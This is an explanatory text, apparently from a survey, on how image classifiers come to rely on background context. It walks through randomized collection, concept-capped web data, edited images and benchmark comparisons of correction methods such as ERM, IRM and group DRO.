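Someone who takes new pictures can break a habit that all photographers share, such as taking cows from the side and camels from the front, by rolling a die to choose each viewpoint. A randomized drug trial works the same way. Doctors might otherwise give a drug to their healthier patients, but a coin toss has no connection with anyone's health, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. For the animals, a coin toss would replace climate as the cause of the ground:

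climate → animal, and coin toss → ground

No path now links the animal to the ground, so the engineer does not need to record the climate or even know that it matters.

Choosing the ground in each image at random makes only the ground unrelated to the animal. Randomly assigning each photographer an animal to photograph would also balance the camera, the country and anything else settled before the assignment across animals. Neither method removes context that the animal itself produces, such as hoofprints.

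### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, randomized the context of household objects. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to take photographs at home with their phones, in four steps:

1. The worker chooses an object they own from a list of ten, or asks for another list. Rarer objects come up more often, to even out the numbers.
2. The program picks one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations.
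3. An animated box on the phone's screen shows how to turn the object. The worker lines the object up with the box and takes the picture.
4. The worker confirms that the picture is sharp and shows the right object, and someone else checks it later.

Workers saw no pictures of the objects, except rough sketches of forks and spoons, because an example might have influenced which chair or mug they chose.

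The rooms, viewpoints and rotations make 600 combinations, but each of the 313 object types has only about 160 pictures. Randomization works without filling every combination, because a hammer is still as likely as a kettle to be photographed in the bedroom.

Rejecting pictures after they are taken can reintroduce selection. Workers took 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. They discarded photographs of screens, pictures from workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds, and pictures taken in the wrong room. If workers told to photograph a kettle in a bedroom often left it in the kitchen, discarding those pictures would leave too few kettles in bedrooms. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that rejections may have skewed the distribution and that some correlations remain, such as people holding some objects more often than others.

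### How large was the drop?

Six networks trained on ImageNet, dating from 2012 to 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 types of object. Barbu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the randomized features. One network scored, on average across the types, 15 points higher in the best room for each type than in the worst. The corresponding gaps were 15 points for viewpoint and 20 for rotation.

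Ranking the rooms separately for each object exaggerates their effect. The network was right 29% of the time overall, and each object had about 41 pictures per room. For an object it recognised 29% of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. Chance produces a smaller gap for objects that the network nearly always or almost never recognises, so the rooms may have had some effect, but this breakdown is not enough to measure it.

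Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet pictures often show several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures usually show one, so a network that names the table instead of the labelled chair is marked wrong. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 pictures and tested networks on the contents of the boxes, which recovered 10 to 15 points of the reported loss in accuracy. In a comparison that used Borji's own code for both the full and cropped pictures, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy remained. Because cropping removes both other objects and misleading scenery, it can't show which of them caused the errors.

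Newer models have closed most of the gap without training on randomized photographs. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports ObjectNet scores of 44.3% to 68.9% for OpenAI's CLIP models, depending on size, and 77.2% for the largest of the paper's own models. By 2025 the best image-text models scored close to 88% on the object types that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven human annotators scored around 95%.

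ObjectNet's licence forbids training on it, but its creators did so in one experiment, retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on some of the pictures and testing it on others. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. On 11 ordinary datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues take the smaller gain as a sign that ObjectNet has few shortcuts that a network can learn quickly. It also suggests that a few randomized pictures are not enough to fix a network whose features handle unusual views badly.

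### Planning what to vary

A causal graph can help designers decide what to vary before anyone takes a picture. *On the Use of Causal Models to Build Better Datasets* (Garcea, Morra and Lamberti, 2021) recommends that designers first find out how people will collect, label and select the images, then draw a graph of every factor that affects them, and then decide what to randomize or stratify. Stratifying means sampling separately within each value of a factor.

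Their industrial example is a system that detects wet roads in surveillance camera images. The camera's site, the time of day and the season are confounders because each affects both how often the road is wet and how the image looks. The frames were sampled at random, which prevents selection bias but not confounding, because a rainy site still supplies more wet frames. Taking equal numbers of wet and dry frames from each camera in each season would break the link between wetness and both site and season.

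For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned 61,940 photographs of 40 types of object from more than 4,500 workers. They stratified by region, collecting roughly equal numbers of each type from each of six world regions. Knowing a picture's region therefore barely helps to predict which object it shows. Commissioning pictures also avoids selection by what people choose to post online, and the stoves in GeoDE look more used than those in ImageNet.

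The workers still decided which stove to photograph, and it was probably in a kitchen. The instructions also asked for a single, well-lit, unobstructed object filling at least a quarter of the frame, which makes the pictures more alike. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a classic warning about such designs from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. He showed that a deliberately chosen sample of Italian towns gave poor results for variables that nobody had controlled.

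To test GeoDE as training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained the last layer of a network on 38,353 ImageNet pictures, then replaced about three-quarters of them with GeoDE pictures.

| Test pictures | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| GeoDE, all regions | 66.9% | 87.8% |
| Dollar Street, 13 types of object | 60% | 69% |

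The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 to 3.3 points. But accuracy on European pictures rose by 20 points, even though ImageNet already had plenty of pictures from Europe. Much of the gain on GeoDE probably came from training on pictures collected in the same way as the test pictures, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. On Dollar Street, a separate set of photographs from homes around the world, accuracy rose by 9 points, which is a fairer estimate of the gain, but it fell for dustbins, stoves and medicine.

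Each GeoDE picture cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time. ObjectNet's workers earned about $10 an hour and took about a minute and a half per object, so each picture kept cost roughly 48 cents in wages. At GeoDE's price, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost over $400 million.

### Capping each concept

Builders of web-scale datasets can instead even out the pictures that already exist. OpenAI said that it had limited how many image-text pairs each search term could contribute to CLIP's training data, but it did not release the data or the full method. Xu and colleagues reconstructed the procedure and called it MetaCLIP. It uses a list of 500,000 words and phrases from Wikipedia and WordNet, and never examines the images:

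1. Find every entry on the list that appears in each caption, and discard captions with none.
2. Count the captions that match each entry.
3. Give each entry a selection probability of 1 if its count is below a cap t, and t/count otherwise.
4. For each caption, make a random draw for every entry it matches, and keep the pair if any draw succeeds.

In a pool of 1.6 billion image-text pairs, 16,000 metadata entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches. With the per-entry threshold t set to 20,000, the procedure kept about 400 million pairs. Xu and colleagues say that only 20,000 of the 54 million captions containing "photo" are kept, but their algorithm keeps more. For example, if a caption containing "photo" also names a rare bird, the bird's name guarantees that the caption is kept.

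The cap removed three-quarters of the data, yet a small CLIP model trained on the rest scored 65.5% on ImageNet, compared with 61.9% for one trained on the whole pool. The model trained on the capped set was much better at identifying bird species (63.4% against 50.8%) but worse at identifying car models (70.7% against 77.0%).

These scores do not measure whether capping separates objects from their contexts, and the cow dataset shows how it can fail to. Suppose every caption names the animal and the ground. The words "cow", "camel", "grass" and "sand" then each appear 740 times, so the dataset is already balanced by concept. With a cap of 74, a caption is selected for each of its two words with probability 0.1, so every caption survives with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, whichever animal and ground it names.

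| Group | Before | After, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 720 | 137 |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 4 |
| Camel on grass | 20 | 4 |
| Camel on sand | 720 | 137 |

Grass is still under 97.3% of the cows. If the four words had different counts, capping could raise or lower the odds ratio, depending on which animal and which ground were rarer. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes a simplified version of the procedure as a single balancing step applied only to the keyword distribution. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on a MetaCLIP collection did no better in the worst UrbanCars group than models trained on unfiltered web data.

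A cap of 20 on each pair of concepts would fix the cow example, leaving the same 80 pictures as subsampling. But 500,000 entries form about 125 billion pairs. A caption in the pool matches 3.5 entries on average, so 1.6 billion captions contain roughly 7 billion pairs, or one for every 18 possible pairs. Most combinations never occur, and a cap cannot create them. It also cannot balance a background that the caption leaves out.

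*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the procedure to more than 300 languages, setting a separate cap for each so that rare concepts make up the same share of matches in all of them. A small model scored 64.7% on ImageNet with separate caps and 61.1% with a single cap shared by all languages.

Chuang and colleagues also report that worldwide data made models significantly better on geographically diverse tests. With the same amount of training, a large model's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 65.8% on landmarks, but only from 93.4% to 94.3% on GeoDE, and it stayed at 37.2% on Dollar Street. They consider GeoDE "probably saturated", as all the models they tested scored above 91% on it. Averages this high could still hide differences between regions.

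### Generated and edited pictures

Editing a photograph to put the cow on sand simulates an intervention on the background. If the edit is clean, the result approximates the missing picture needed to check counterfactual invariance directly.

A counterfactual generative network builds a picture from parts that the user controls separately. It produces a mask m, which is 1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside, a texture f for the object and a background b. At each pixel,

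image = m × f + (1 − m) × b.

Each part of the network takes its own class as input, so the network can combine a cow's outline and texture with a camel's usual background. Choosing the background's class at random makes the background independent of the label. More recent editing methods use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in small steps, guided by a written description. An engineer can keep the cow's pixels and have the model fill in the rest to match "a sandy beach".

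Edited images are useful for testing models. *Concept Regions Matter*, for example, moved objects to kitchens and railway tracks. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the backgrounds of rotated objects with plain grey. Most models did worse, but the best ones improved, so the original backgrounds had been hurting their performance.

Training on edited pictures is riskier, because editing leaves traces. Suppose an engineer adds 700 edited pictures to each of the two small groups in the cow dataset, so that all four groups have 720.

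| Picture | Cows | Camels |
|---|---|---|
| Sand, edited | 700 | 0 |
| Sand, original | 20 | 720 |
| Grass, edited | 0 | 700 |
| Grass, original | 720 | 20 |

The ground no longer predicts the animal overall. But a network that can detect the traces of editing can use one rule for edited pictures and another for originals. Among the originals, the ground still gives odds of 36 to 1, so the network could rely on it in real photographs as much as before. Editing every picture, including by moving cows from one meadow to another, would stop the traces from predicting the label, but what the network learned might not transfer to unedited photographs. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP on pasted objects, it did not become less dependent on familiar pairs in generated pictures.

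A generator also learns from photographs that people chose to take and post. The prompt "a cow on a beach" specifies the animal and the ground, and the model fills in the rest from its training data. Suppose those data show 90% of cows from the side and 90% of camels from the front. If the model's output keeps those proportions, the generated dataset will have an odds ratio of 81 between animal and viewpoint, even if the ground is perfectly balanced across animals. Editing only the background of real photographs also leaves the photographers' choice of viewpoint in place. The engineer would have to request cows seen from the front as well, and the training data may contain few examples of those.

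Rare combinations pose a similar problem. Weighting reuses the 20 real pictures of cows on sand, while a generator extrapolates from them and everything else it has learned, so it may give the cow a camel's colouring. People can be paid to check for such errors. An automatic check with CLIP would cost less, but it might reject good pictures of cows on sand, as it might when filtering web photographs.

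## How the methods compare on the same tests

Most of the reported gains from adjustment, reweighting and invariance training come from the papers that introduced these methods. Each paper uses its own datasets, network and baseline, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods. Ranking them requires studies that test every method on the same images, with the same network and number of tuning attempts.

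### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with nine algorithms and seven datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or different camera-trap locations. Each algorithm is trained on all the environments but one and tested on the one left out. The researchers tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm for each left-out environment and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

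DomainBed compares three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The first picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments. The second, "leave one out", holds out each training environment in turn. The third, the oracle rule, uses pictures from the hidden environment, which an engineer would not have.

| Method | Training environments | Leave one out | Oracle |
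|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

CORAL and MMD penalize a network when the distribution of its features differs between environments. In DomainBed's tests, no algorithm's average accuracy beat that of ordinary training (ERM) by as much as one percentage point, whichever rule was used to select models. DomainBed's version of ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, random changes to the training pictures and careful tuning. This suggests that many earlier papers had compared their methods with weak versions of ERM.

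The averages don't show IRM's large lead on the coloured digits with the oracle rule, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. With settings chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. Colour predicts the label well in most of those environments, so this rule favours settings that let IRM use colour. On the other six datasets, IRM trailed ERM by nearly 2 points on average even with the oracle rule. On the camera-trap pictures, IRM was 0.7 points ahead with settings chosen on the training environments and 1.8 points behind with the oracle rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

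Later repeats mostly agree. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists updated DomainBed scores for six datasets, with ERM at 70.9%, IRM at 70.6% and CORAL at 71.8%. In *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), which trained its models only on features from an ERM network, ERM averaged 62.0% over five datasets and IRM 60.1%. IRM was slightly ahead on four of the five, but scored only 22.7% against ERM's 33.5% on DomainNet, a large collection in several visual styles. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and beat all the recent methods it was compared with on DomainBed.

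*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that no method consistently beat ERM on chest X-rays from different hospitals, and many did significantly worse. On a set of intensive-care records, ERM did as well in the new region as models trained on that region's data. The change of region had therefore caused no loss of accuracy to repair, and a stronger invariance penalty made the results worse.

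Even pictures from the new environment may not help. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) gave several methods a few unlabelled test pictures from versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and the coloured digits, and some did worse than ERM. According to the paper, methods that match the overall distribution of features can align backgrounds instead of objects, which is the same weakness Veitch and colleagues found in the marginal penalty. The paper's own method, which does not match those distributions, improved on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 6.6% on the digits.

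### Results by type of shift

DomainBed averages over very different problems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separated them. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. Their analysis treats a picture as object features s plus context z and splits the probability of a label into three factors:

P(y | s, z) = [P(s | y) / P(s)] × [P(z | y, s) / P(z | s)] × P(y).

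The first factor depends on the object, the second on the context and the third on the frequency of the class. In the cow dataset, if the animal's shape and the ground are independent within each class, the second factor is 36 times as large for "cow" as for "camel" when the background is grass. Changes in the second and third factors between training and test give four types of shift.

The researchers trained a network's features and its last layer separately, balancing the data for one or the other, to find out which part benefits from correction. The table gives the improvement over ERM in worst-group accuracy.

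| Type of shift | Example | Balanced last layer | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Cows mostly on grass, camels on sand | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Far more cows than camels | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few pictures of either animal on snow | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalization | No training pictures on snow | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The result for spurious correlations supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that models trained in the ordinary way learn the object's features but give them too little weight in the last layer. None of the methods helped with contexts missing from the training data, which violate positivity.

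The main results are for the hardest setting, in which neither the training nor the validation pictures have group labels. Methods that normally use these labels instead treat each class as a group. The results for this setting do not include IRM.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 82.1% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 82.6% | 60.1% |
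| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 64.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 81.4% | 66.2% |

On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with a spurious correlation but no marked class imbalance, the best method raised worst-group accuracy by only 3 points. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the rarest group belongs to the smaller class (waterbirds on land, blond men), so balancing the classes also gives that group more weight. Much of the gain on those two datasets may therefore come from correcting class sizes rather than from breaking the link between class and context. There is also less to correct in MetaShift, because its smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training pictures, compared with about 1% in the other two.

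Across models, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's answers for a label that are correct, and worst-case precision is that share for the label where it is lowest. A model that answers "blond" more readily will recognise more blond men but will also call more dark-haired people blond.

### Validation labels and pretraining

Many methods described as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings. *Change is Hard* compared rules for stopping training without group labels against an oracle that picks the point of highest worst-group accuracy. Across six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the oracle's on average, and 18.6 points below on CelebA. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points on average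 and 5.0 on CelebA.

Worst-class accuracy is an easy substitute, but it works only if the worst group lowers the accuracy of its class. In the cow dataset, the classifier that relies on the ground gets every cow on sand wrong, yet it is right on 97.3% of both cows and camels, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would favor it over the classifier that uses only shape. When the imbalance is symmetrical, an engineer still needs some pictures with known contexts.

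Pretraining can matter as much as the method. In *Change is Hard*, worst-group accuracy rose consistently when networks were pretrained on larger and more varied datasets than the standard ImageNet set. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that supervised pretraining on ImageNet and oracle selection may both leak information about the test environment. They recommend training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several hidden environments. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* similarly suggests that recent record results may reflect better pretrained networks rather than better methods.

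### Suppressing one cue and strengthening another

Waterbirds has one misleading cue, but photographs usually have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to test what happens when a method corrects for only some of them. The background and a second object in the image each match the type of car in 95% of training images. The table shows the change in accuracy from the training mix of groups to groups where one or both cues are misleading.

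| Method | Cues labelled for training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Second object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

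Subsampling by background makes both backgrounds equally common for each type of car, but the second object still matches the car type in 19 of every 20 pictures. This blocks the causal path through the background but leaves the path through the object open, and the network then relies on the object more than before. Subsampling with labels for both cues nearly closed the gaps, but it kept only 1% of the pictures, and accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

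Methods that infer the groups had the same problem, and the cue they strengthened depended on when in training they inferred the groups. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the second object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, which infers environments from such a network, left gaps of 4.2 points for the background and 24.7 for the object when it used the network after one pass. With the network after two passes, the gaps were 21.5 and 6.8 points.

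Li and colleagues also found an unplanned cue in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark naming a carton factory or a contact person. Sellers' habits had thus linked the watermark to the class. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP models lost only 4 to 5 points overall, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points.

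The evidence for a trade-off between cues is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points, but this is a difference of only three pictures because ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026) reran several methods on UrbanCars. It measured worst-group accuracy and how often a network's prediction changed when only the background changed.

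| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Answers changed by the background |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| SPARE, common optimizer | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| EIIL | 25.1% | 21.2% |
| SPARE, its own paper's optimizer | 32.3% | 19.2% |
| ShortcutProbe | 88.5% | 5.6% |
| Peel, with a hand-made list | 94.1% | 1.0% |

SPARE tries to detect groups early in training. Changing its optimizer altered its score by 9 points, more than the gap between ERM and EIIL, so tuning can easily decide a ranking. Group labels probably matter too. When both cues were misleading, EIIL raised accuracy from 28% to 51% in Li and colleagues' study, which used group labels to choose when to stop training. In the new study, which lists EIIL as using no labels, accuracy rose only from 37% to 42%.

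The two high scores also depend on extra information. ShortcutProbe uses validation pictures with class labels, and in UrbanCars those pictures have neither correlation. Peel, the paper's own method, uses a hand-made list. The best of the three models that Sarridis and colleagues single out scored 86.4% in its worst UrbanCars group with no correction. It is a different kind of network and was never trained on the unbalanced pictures, so its score is weak evidence about the methods. Still, the result suggests that an engineer should try a good pretrained model before correcting a poor one.

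### Can the benchmarks test the claim?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM does well on DomainBed because of the benchmark's choice of test data: relying on context still improves accuracy in many of the held-out environments. If so, ERM's success there doesn't show that spurious correlations do little harm in practice.

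In the cow example, suppose 96% of the animals in a new region stand on their typical ground. The classifier that follows the ground scores 96%, and the one that uses only shape scores 95%, so the benchmark ranks the wrong classifier first. In a region where 80% of the animals stand on their typical ground, they score 80% and 95%. The test exposes the reliance on context only if that share is lower than the shape classifier's accuracy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a general condition of this kind, that the misleading correlation must reverse in the test data or become much less informative.

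The same reasoning gives a check that doesn't require knowing the cues. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The two cow classifiers fit this pattern in the first region, where the one that scores higher on familiar pictures (97.3% against 95%) also scores higher on new ones. In the second region, the order on new pictures reverses. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should not appear when a test meets their conditions, yet they found one in most of the leading benchmarks they audited. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change a correlation in the data.

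Spawrious, an artificial benchmark of generated dog pictures, pairs each breed with one background, or groups of breeds with groups of backgrounds, and changes the pairings for the test. *Peel, Don't Whack* also uses its hardest versions. Results also depend on the choice of training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added an environment to the coloured digits in which colour was correlated with the label in the same direction as in the most difficult environment. Accuracy in the worst environment then came much closer to accuracy in the others, so the dataset was no longer a severe test of reliance on colour.

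Poor benchmarks cannot explain all of DomainBed's results, however. The coloured digits do reverse the correlation, but IRM beat ERM on them by a wide margin only when the researchers chose its settings with the oracle. With the leave-one-out rule, IRM led by about 2 points, and both methods scored below 40%. A better benchmark would not help a method if its users cannot find the right settings.

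A practical reply is that if context remains useful in most new places, an engineer working in those places loses nothing by using ordinary training. Salaudeen does not dispute this for every application. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* focuses on critical situations in which a model must not depend on context. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted the datasets. They asked why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

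Existing benchmarks may still contain the necessary pictures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some subsets contained over half of the test set. A deliberate search will find some such pictures by chance, but the researchers report that the pictures in a subset also had related content, which chance would not explain.

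### Fixes for large vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures are too expensive to retrain from scratch, so most fixes adjust a finished model. One such fix is unlearning, further training meant to remove a particular behaviour. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, from August 2026, sorts pictures into a set to retain and a set to forget. In its most successful version, the retain set shows an object without its usual context, and the forget set shows the context without the object.

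The model answers whether the object is present. Training raises the probability of the correct "yes" on the retain set and adds a penalty for "yes" on the forget set:

(2λ/β) × average of ln(1 + rᵝ),

where r is the new model's probability of "yes" divided by the original model's, and λ and β are constants. As r approaches zero, the penalty has less and less effect on the weights, which helps to keep the model from forgetting more than it should.

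For cows, the two sets would be cows on sand and meadows without cows. A model trained only on these could learn the opposite shortcut and answer "no" whenever it is asked if a meadow contains a cow. The test therefore needs all four combinations of object and context, which the paper uses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, so the shortcut had not simply reversed, but both final scores are only about 10 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

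Only the experiment with CLIP on Waterbirds includes standard baselines.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the paper's version of Waterbirds | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Unlearning with masked objects and backgrounds | 83.5% | 75.1% |
| Unlearning with the sets described above | 90.9% | 79.6% |

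Plain fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement in the worst group, where it beat both group DRO and one version of unlearning. The best version of unlearning scored 2.5 points higher than fine-tuning in the worst group and almost 10 points higher in average accuracy.

For the larger models, the main comparisons are with the original model, with RaVL and between unlearning losses, but not with plain fine-tuning on the same pictures. The paper also gives conflicting accuracies for the corrected LLaVA-1.6, 71.9% in one table and 78.3% in another, on what appears to be the same benchmark. On POPE, the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.6 recognised rose from 54.5% to 96.2%, so the improvement does not come only from answering "no" more often.

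Plain fine-tuning can also work on large models. Yang and colleagues, who collected GPT-4o's errors in SpuriVerse, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures with some types of spurious cue and tested them on pictures with others. As the share of spurious-cue pictures in the training set grew, both models did better on the new cues but worse on ordinary pictures. They may have learned to rely less on context even where it helps.

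Few studies have compared causal methods with simple baselines on models of this kind. Hu and colleagues compared Causal-LLaVA with the original LLaVA, but not with a version of LLaVA that had an ordinary module of the same size. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) reports an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, but for recognising sarcasm and sentiment in posts with pictures. In its training data, ceramic mugs were unusually common in sarcastic posts. The simplest version of its method runs the model on the irrelevant parts of the picture alone and on those of the text alone, then subtracts a share of each result from the original prediction. Validation data determine how much to subtract, and each answer takes three runs of the model instead of one.
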